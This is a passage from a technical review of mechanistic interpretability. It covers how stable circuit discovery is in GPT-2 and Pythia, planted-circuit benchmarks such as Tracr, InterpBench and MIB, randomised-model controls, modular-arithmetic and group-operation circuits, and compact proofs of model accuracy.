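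To measure this risk, Mahale studied IOI in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the measure of success, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two of these analyses give different claims:

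flip rate = 1 − [sum over claims of n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses agree on it. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80%, but the most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from only 41.1% of the analyses. Another 28.5% gave "late layers, sparse". The flip rate was 73.2%.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 had 10 edges and 2,067 had 10,000, nearly a third of the edges in the model. A 10-edge circuit could contain the last steps of a mechanism while a 10,000-edge circuit contains nearly all of it, so "late" and "early" need not contradict each other. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the claim, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The discovered circuits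 therefore carry some information about where the behaviour is, but two reasonable analysts would still disagree about the layers more than a quarter of the time. Agreeing on the measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, only reduced the original flip rate from 73.2% to 59.4%.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were right on the same examples, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

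Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but circuits with their accuracies would agree on about 59.7% by chance, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence against Makou and colleagues' explanation, because circuits that do the same computation should tend to succeed on the same examples.

### Varying the inputs or the analyst's settings

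Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the analyst's settings fixed. All 75 of their circuits came from ACDC with the same type of ablation and one threshold for each model. Mahale kept the task fixed and changed the settings. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, choosing a different set of questions to ask about a model can change which explanations fit equally well. Both findings could therefore be correct, because one procedure might keep selecting from a single group of interchangeable circuits while other procedures select from other groups.

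The studies also set different standards for a working circuit. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Mahale's smallest circuits were correct about 51% of the time, close to guessing between two names. There is no reason to expect circuits that don't do the task to agree. Just over half of the circuits in the analysis passed on a single measure, comprehensiveness, which only 13 of 3,960 failed.

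This doesn't explain everything, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. Circuits that accurate make few errors to compare, and two noisy versions of one mechanism could fail on different borderline examples, so a low kappa is weak evidence of different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues' circuits may also have a low kappa, since their agreement was close to chance. A better comparison would match Mahale's accurate circuits for size and test whether edges found with one group of settings help circuits found with another.

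### What to do when several circuits pass

When several explanations pass the tests, researchers have proposed adding criteria, reporting all the explanations that pass, describing what they have in common, and accepting more than one. By the definition of understanding used earlier, a good response should help a person answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, using an account that is true of the model.

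Adding criteria can narrow the candidates to one circuit if the new criteria are well-chosen interventions. In the two-pathway example, they rule out the false circuits and leave one that correctly predicts what happens when either node changes. Simplicity is less helpful. Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether a researcher should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, as stricter forms of causal abstraction do, and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing circuits, and there are too many to try them all.

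*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations if the evidence can't narrow it down. Before the interventions in the two-pathway example, this set contains A alone, B alone, and A and B together. All three predict that the output will equal the input, but their predictions differ for when A is set to 0. Reporting all three shows which predictions the evidence supports, though it doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the model. A set of 45,543 explanations would need a summary, and listing only the parts they all share may summarize them poorly. A alone and B alone share no nodes, and in Pythia-1.4B the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

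A more abstract description can be true of many circuits. Makou and colleagues found that the shared core contained most of a known two-step copying mechanism, in which one set of heads marks each token with the token before it and induction heads use these marks to find what to copy. Someone who knows this can predict how the model will handle new tokens and what disabling the induction heads would do, though not which individual edges matter. In Mahale's study, vaguer claims also changed less often, but even the simplest statement, which had only two possible values, changed in 39.5% of pairs and fell short of the 80% threshold. A description can also be too abstract to include any mechanism. "The model gives the name that occurs once" fits every IOI circuit because it doesn't describe the model's insides, so it can't be used to predict the effects of changing them.

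Accepting several explanations is harmless when they address different questions or always lead to the same predictions, as the two formulations of mechanics do. The explanations "A alone" and "B alone" lead to different predictions about what happens when A is set to 0, so they can't both be true of the model. A pragmatist might still accept either one for a limited purpose, such as predicting ordinary outputs. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute over the subspace illusion in a similar way. On their reading, Wu and colleagues could defend an explanation that relies on a normally dormant pathway because the explanation still helps people predict and control the model.

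These results don't refute Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour. The two-pathway model has a definite structure even when the faithfulness test can't reveal it. But a researcher who claims that a particular circuit is that explanation needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

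## Known answers and null results as controls

No one knows the true IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so researchers cannot check whether a search method's output is correct. They can instead test the method on a network whose algorithm they already know and on one that has learned nothing, much as a laboratory checks a new virus test on samples with and without the virus.

### Compiling a program into weights

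*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer's parts can do. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, like an MLP block. A select-aggregate operation chooses some positions and averages their values, like an attention head.

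One such program is behind Miller and colleagues' example of a model that tracks the proportion of "x" tokens. It marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. List the values that each node could take.
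3. Translate each node into an MLP block or attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers so that each comes after those it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. One MLP block and one attention head perform the whole computation, so the known correct explanation is short and exact.

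But compiled models look little like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they have no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" model still worked with six dimensions. A compressed sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single number. Even this limited training changed how the model worked, so the program was no longer an exact description to check explanations against.

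### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train an ordinary-looking transformer to implement a chosen algorithm. They build on interchange intervention training, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a component of the network and trains the network so that swapping the component's activation has the same effect as swapping the variable's value.

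This training never swaps the activations of components without an assigned variable, so those components can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component outputs exactly that, while two others output 5x and −5x. The extra terms cancel, so the network passes every swap of the assigned component. But if x is 1 and a researcher replaces only the 5x component's activation with its value for x = 4, the answer changes from 5 to 20. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swap an unassigned component. They trained the network until it passed both kinds of swap on every validation example.

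The benchmark has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The other has six layers of four heads and contains a simplified IOI circuit. The models' weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks, and ACDC behaves more like it does on normal networks when run on these models than when run on compiled ones. Under resampling and mean ablation, only the planted components affect the answer. Under zero ablation, other components also affect it, because the training lets them supply a constant signal.

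Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on 16 of the models. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random edge from the planted circuit above a random edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC clearly beat a method that learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons based on hand-found circuits had found no clear difference between the two. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

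### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (2025) combines one planted IOI circuit with four normally trained models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. A circuit for a task means little if the model can't do the task, which limits which models and tasks can be paired. GPT-2 small has 92% accuracy on IOI but at most 10% on the other tasks.

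The benchmark has two tracks. The circuit localisation track tests methods for finding the edges that matter, and MIB scores them at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For the planted circuit, it uses AUROC instead because the right edges are known. The causal variable localisation track uses interchange interventions to test methods for finding the part of an activation that holds a named variable.

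Attribution and mask optimisation did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into readable parts, were no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a later competition in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both improved circuit localisation. Non-linear methods brought substantial gains in finding variables, but those gains need their own control because sufficiently flexible maps can also succeed on networks with random weights.

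MIB has no known correct circuits for the trained models. Its scores on those models show which method finds the most faithful circuits, and they have all the limits of faithfulness scores.

### Is a planted circuit a fair test?

Planted circuits may be too simple to be a realistic test. Gupta and colleagues accept that their models are very small and that each does only one thing, whereas a language model does many things with the same components. They argue that the benchmark is still useful as a worst-case check, because a method that fails on these models won't give faithful results on large ones. Lindner and colleagues likewise call success on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

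The reply is partly right, but a method can also fail for reasons specific to planted models. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their planted models, perhaps because they had trained the models to perfection, and suggest that this hurt gradient-based methods. In MIB, which compares a different set of methods, mask optimisation was among the best. A ranking from planted circuits may therefore not carry over to ordinarily trained models.

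Some networks also probably have no single correct circuit. Strict training deliberately removes redundancy, so InterpBench can't show how a method handles two pathways that are each sufficient. And the reference circuit is valid only for certain interventions, as the zero-ablation result shows. A defender could reply that the reference circuit doesn't have to be the only acceptable one, because knowing which components carry the varying information is enough to show that a method omitting them has missed something real. Benchmark designers could also plant two sufficient pathways and check whether a method reports both. Even when a correct circuit is known, it may not get the highest score. Geng and colleagues found worse circuits that outscored InterpBench's reference circuits.

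### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity was significantly related to the task, because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and if an analyst tests 10,000 of them separately at the 5% level, about 500 will pass by chance.

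*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this with a BERT model whose weights are random. The paper runs the model on 300 film reviews and correlates summaries of each layer's activations with the reviews' sentiment. Several correlations are nominally significant, and a probe predicts sentiment better than chance. The usual statistical correction would deal with the correlations, but the probe is a harder case because its success is real. Different words still produce different activations in a random network, so a classifier can learn from them even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

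The paper concludes that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should specify which questions it has to answer about the model, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they measure error. If q is a question drawn from the chosen set, the expected error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the answers are. For a faithfulness test, the candidates are circuits, the question is what the model outputs, and D might be KL divergence. Researchers should then report the error that remains, how uncertain the estimate is, and which rival hypotheses it has beaten.

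Random weights are one such rival. Others include randomising a single block, rotating a layer's activations at random, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained checkpoint. Each answers a different question, such as whether the structure was already present in the token vectors. The test itself is simple. Run the whole method on B randomised models, and compute

p = (1 + number of randomised models that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

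With 100 randomised models, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 randomised models.

| Property the probe predicts | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from the randomised models |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Only the middle layers beat the randomised models |
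| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | The last layers clearly beat models that kept the trained token vectors but had random blocks |

In the geography experiment, the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and trained blocks did slightly better than random ones. Most of what the probe found was therefore present before the model had computed anything. The sentiment result shows that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that BERT computes sentiment, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

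All three experiments use probes, so they don't show how often circuit methods produce dead salmons. The best evidence on that comes from other work, such as that of Méloux and colleagues, who exhaustively searched tiny networks and found many incompatible explanations even when the weights were random.

### Working subnetworks in untrained networks

Methods that learn a mask can find a subnetwork that performs a task even when the full network's weights were never trained. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) fixed an image classifier's weights at random values, trained only a score for each connection, and kept the connections with the highest scores. One large random network contained a subnetwork that classified photographs as well as ResNet-34, a smaller network with trained weights.

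The full random network performed no better than chance, so the subnetwork explains nothing about the full network's behaviour. The search created the ability by choosing what to delete. A mask search in GPT-2 small could do the same on a smaller scale, and this may have happened with the three-edge IOI circuit. That search has much less freedom because it chooses among edges instead of millions of individual weights, but that may still be enough.

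As a control, researchers can run the same search on a randomised copy of the model. The usual faithfulness score won't work because it divides by the model's preference for "Mary", which is close to zero in a random copy. Researchers could compare accuracy on the task instead. If the search reaches 85% on random copies, a circuit with 87% accuracy in the trained model is weak evidence of a learned mechanism. Requiring a circuit to match the intact model's whole output, including its mistakes, also makes the search less likely to produce a solution that the model doesn't use.

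### Variance in circuit discovery

If a circuit is an estimate, it should come with a measure of how much it would change if the study were repeated. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard examined this for circuits found by EAP-IG in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They resampled and paraphrased the prompts, varied the settings and added noise to the interventions, and found that the circuits' structure varied a great deal.

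Seth and colleagues report more stable results for coarser circuits made of whole components. They ran EAP-IG on three random samples of prompts for each of two tasks in six models. The average overlap between two circuits (the components they share divided by all those in either) ranged from 0.80, for IOI in GPT-2 small, to 0.92. They list a circuit size of 46 components for one of the IOI runs in GPT-2 small. Two circuits of that size with an overlap of 0.80 share about 41 components. Two random sets of 46 from the model's 156 components would have an overlap of about 0.17.

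This stability applies to one method with fixed settings. When Seth and colleagues compared six algorithms on IOI, nine of EAP-IG's top 15 components were among 15 heads from the published circuit. Contextual decomposition, which tracks how much each component contributes to the answer, had none of those heads in its top 15, yet its circuit scored 89% and 100% on two faithfulness tests. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because 12 of its top 15 components were MLP blocks, which the published circuit leaves out. An error bar from resampled prompts alone would not have shown this mismatch.

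### What each control rules out

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted circuit | The method misses a mechanism known to be there | Whether it copes with larger or redundant mechanisms |
| Randomised model | The method would score as well with nothing learned | Which learned mechanism is responsible |
| Random circuits of equal size | The circuit scores well only because of its size | Whether a different circuit would do as well |
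| Repeated discovery | The circuit depends on one sample or setting | Errors that every run shares |
| Held-out inputs | The circuit fits only the prompts used to find it | Whether the intact model works the same way |
| Pre-registration | The researcher chose the analysis after seeing the results | Whether the planned analysis was a good one |

Comparing a circuit with random circuits is simple, but it is often a weak test. Seth and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuit for IOI scored 7.2 times as high as random circuits of the same size in Llama-3.2-1B, but only 1.2 times as high in Gemma-2-2B. For Greater-Than, random circuits were easy to beat because they scored zero or below in all six models.

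Held-out inputs matter most for methods with many adjustable parts, such as a mask with a separate setting for every edge. They should differ from the original prompts in ways that would not matter if the explanation is correct. For example, MIB's private test set for IOI uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data.

Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the results. Psychologists adopted it after many well-known findings failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends it for this field. It suits circuit work because the analyst has many choices to make, and Mahale's pre-registered study of 15,840 combinations shows it is practical. A researcher can first look for a circuit in any way that seems promising, without pre-registering the search, then register a prediction about what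 the circuit will do on new prompts or under a new intervention.

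## Small circuits checked to the end

When researchers plant a circuit in a network, they can check an explanation against what they built. They can't do this for networks trained in the ordinary way, but a few of those are so small, and their tasks so simple, that researchers can run every possible input and compare the results with exact mathematics. These networks have some of the best-verified circuit explanations in the field. Later researchers still had to revise several of these explanations, which shows that even a well-tested explanation can miss a lot.

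### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number P. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113. The transformer had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. There are only 12,769 possible input pairs, and they trained it on 30% of them.

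According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network treats each number as a set of angles. For a frequency k, the number a sits ka/113 of a full turn round a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The first layer of weights turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. The attention heads and MLP neurons then combine these according to two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

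sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last weights score every candidate answer c with a third:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each candidate answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

For example, 100 + 50 leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 is 44/113 of a turn round the circle (because 14 × 100 = 12 × 113 + 44) and 50 is 22/113. They add up to 66/113, which is the position of 37. But the position of 45 is 65/113, so frequency 14 alone barely separates 45 from the right answer. The network uses five frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

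| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The real network gives the frequencies somewhat different weights. Nanda and colleagues offered several kinds of evidence for this account:

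- The attention weights, neuron activations and logits all rise and fall periodically as the inputs change.
- The weights from the neurons to the logits are almost exactly a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The neuron activations along the ten matching directions follow the sine or cosine of w(a + b), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained.
- Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.
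- Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits did clear harm, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

A strict test of faithfulness counts an improvement in loss as a mismatch too. But both losses here were below one millionth, so the explanation left out little more than noise.

### Learning that test accuracy hides

The network soon got its training examples right but did poorly on the other pairs until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its accuracy on those pairs then rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. To see what had happened before the jump, Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to define two measures that they could compute at any point in training. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the five frequencies in the logits, and excluded loss is the loss on the training data after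 removing those frequencies.

For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising examples without using the waves. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was already building the circuit, although the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only at this stage.

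The network's answers alone would have shown no progress for thousands of epochs. The measures are limited because computing them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and showed that similar networks can use a different one. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant, using a modulus of 59. The constant-attention network couldn't use its attention to multiply, so it averaged the vectors for a and b.

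The difference can be seen on a 12-hour dial, where 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 both come to 1. With 12 at 0° and each hour worth 30°, the clock algorithm adds the angles. For 10 and 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. For 7 and 6, it adds 210° and 180° and gets the same result. The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the pizza instead finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is in the direction of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. For 7 and 6, it is at 195°, almost at the edge. Doubling either angle gives 30°. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, as is the midpoint of any other pair that comes to 1. The area around each such line forms two opposite slices of pizza.

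MLP neurons can double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. But the algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. The midpoints for 12 + 6 and 3 + 9 are both at the centre, although the answers are 6 and 12. A pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies.

For one frequency, the algorithms give these logits:

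clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When c is right, the clock formula gives 1 for every pair, while the pizza formula gives less the further apart a and b are on the circle. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a test:

distance irrelevance = average spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b / its spread among all pairs

A value near 0 means that the distance between the inputs largely determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. A second test measured whether small changes to the vectors for a and b had the same effect on the logits, as they must if the network uses only their average. The effects were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the ordinary one.

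When the researchers isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits. The clock formula, which is wrong for that network, still explained about 75%, because the formulas share a factor. A wrong algorithm can therefore fit well overall, and detecting the error requires a test where the formulas predict different results.

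Gradually replacing constant attention with learned attention produced a sharp change from pizzas to clocks, and some networks may have used both. The two algorithms don't cover every network. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged their numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for future study. They also ran the MLP on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but didn't explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains this step as numerical integration, in which the summed outputs of many neurons, each tuned to a different angle, approximate an integral.

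### Later attempts to unify the accounts

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the network uses an approximate version. Each neuron is active for answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and neurons with different frequencies jointly pick out one answer.

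The theory predicts that in networks with learned embeddings or several hidden layers, the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. Counts from trained clock and pizza networks and plain MLPs fitted this well. The proofs assume that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, a pattern McCracken and colleagues report finding across architectures. The older accounts are still useful alongside the unified one, because someone who knew only the abstract method couldn't predict that a pizza network is less confident about numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

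Modular multiplication had seemed to need a less interpretable algorithm, because networks trained on it appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to researchers' use of a transform suited to addition. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Using a transform based on these powers, which nobody had tried, the paper found that the network uses only a few frequencies and multiplies numbers by adding their exponents.

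The trigonometric identities aren't unique to transformers either. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in a network that does modular addition with images.

### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members and a way to undo each one. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

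Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for combining two members a and b of any finite group. It represents each member g by a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the circuit Nanda's team had found is a special case.

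Their evidence for S₅ came from a small network with one hidden layer. Two families of matrices explained 85% of the variance in its logits, and they could recover ρ(ab) from the activations almost exactly. Removing the ρ(ab) component for the main family raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They found the same algorithm in networks trained on six other groups, though networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different families of matrices.

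Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of single numbers. In their account, neurons detect simple facts, such as whether the two shuffles together move object 1 to place 5. If the first shuffle moves object 1 to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place n to place 5, then object 1 ends up in place 5 only if m = n. A neuron can detect this if the five places are represented by the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It subtracts the number for n from the number for m, and the result is 0 only when m = n. The shuffles that share such a fact form a coset. With five objects and five places there are 25 such facts, enough to identify any shuffle.

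These neurons use the ReLU function, which turns negative values into 0. One neuron therefore can't distinguish a match from a negative difference, and the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues reasoned that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, since it treats both signs alike. Across 128 networks, this change reduced the average loss to less than a millionth of its earlier value. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix multiplication explanation fits their account equally well, and they could not replicate the rest.

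Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. They found that the networks' weights encode sets of points like the four corners of a tetrahedron. Every shuffle of those corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection, so the matrix for each shuffle moves the corners onto one another. A weight pattern built this way has the properties both teams had observed, and any pattern with both properties must be built this way.

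The new account also solved the older puzzle of why networks trained on S₅ learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The favoured family can permute a set of 5 points, while the other needs at least 10. A circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points, so the first family takes 25 neurons and the second takes 100.

Wu and colleagues also ran Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true. The effects were in the same direction as before, so the original results were only weak evidence for the account.

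### Explanations as proofs

To compare the rival accounts, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each one into a proof, using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). In this method, a program uses the network's weights and an interpretation to calculate a lower bound, which is an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A program that tries every input gives the exact accuracy without an interpretation, but it takes a long time. A program that always returns 0% finishes immediately, and its bound is valid for any network. A good interpretation should let a program return a high bound much faster than trying every input.

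The program assumes that whatever the interpretation leaves out will do as much damage as possible, so a false interpretation can make the bound low but never invalid. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, can give a false hypothesis a perfect score.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP. Each transformer had to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one, then copies what it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this interpretation to different degrees. The "unexplained dimensions" in the table are the quantities that the interpretation doesn't supply, so a proof must take them from the network's weights or behaviour.

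| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers, ignoring order | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also group together numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for tightening sums | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

The second proof needed about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound was less than five percentage points lower. Shorter proofs used more of the interpretation but gave looser bounds. When proofs assumed that attention depends only on a number's size, their bounds tended to be higher for networks where this assumption was more accurate.

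The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors accumulate. If 100 errors of 0.1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 10. Simplifying the attention calculation as a whole caused little error, but when Gross and colleagues simplified each of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest that future work might settle for heuristic guarantees about typical errors.

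Later work extended the proofs to networks with ReLU neurons, still on small mathematical tasks. According to Wu and colleagues, the numerical-integration account of the pizza algorithm gives error bounds in linear time, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Their own proof for S₅ first builds an idealised network that follows their account exactly. Symmetry lets the program check this network with a single run. The program then computes a bound on how far the real network can differ from the idealised one.

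On 100 trained networks, this took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exhaustive check. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the networks where the proof failed departed from the account, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points, so the failures exposed gaps in the explanation. The coset account gave 0% for every network, but Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because the account makes some true observations and their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

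### What a short proof leaves open

Running the network on every input gives the best possible bound but explains nothing, so a bound alone can't measure understanding. Gross and colleagues therefore also count the length of the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* endorses using both measures because together they directly reward accuracy and simplicity, and because a bound well above zero generally requires a causal account of the network.

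A proof's length and tightness also depend on the skill of whoever writes it. The proofs in the last two rows of the table use the same interpretation and need about the same number of operations, but a better method of bounding sums doubles the guarantee. The method relies on some parts of the network barely varying, but the researchers already knew this when they wrote the weaker proof.

We can also understand a network well when the proven lower bound on its accuracy is low. Anyone who knows that the head attends to large numbers and copies them can predict the network's answer to almost any input, and can say roughly what would happen if the head attended to small numbers instead. Yet the shorter proofs based on that knowledge guarantee an accuracy far below the true one.

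A proof can be short and tight without giving understanding, because a computer might find one in terms that nobody could follow. Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. A compact proof is therefore strong evidence that an interpretation is true of the network and omits little that matters to the network's accuracy, but a separate test is needed to show whether a person can use the interpretation.

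Every such proof also needs an exact definition of success. The task of finding the largest of four numbers has one, but nobody has written down a formal rule for which word should come next in an ordinary sentence.

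## Whether small circuits are building blocks for understanding large models

Researchers who work out how a tiny network adds numbers usually hope to learn something about language models too. The idea that people could understand a large network by understanding its small circuits comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that the basic units of a neural network are features, which people can study and understand. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

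The circuits that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, often had fewer than a dozen features. In one of them, a car detector takes input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights favour windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom, so a person can read a rough definition of a car from the weights.

Getting from such examples to an understanding of a large language model takes an argument with four premises:

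1. A large model divides into parts that people can understand separately.
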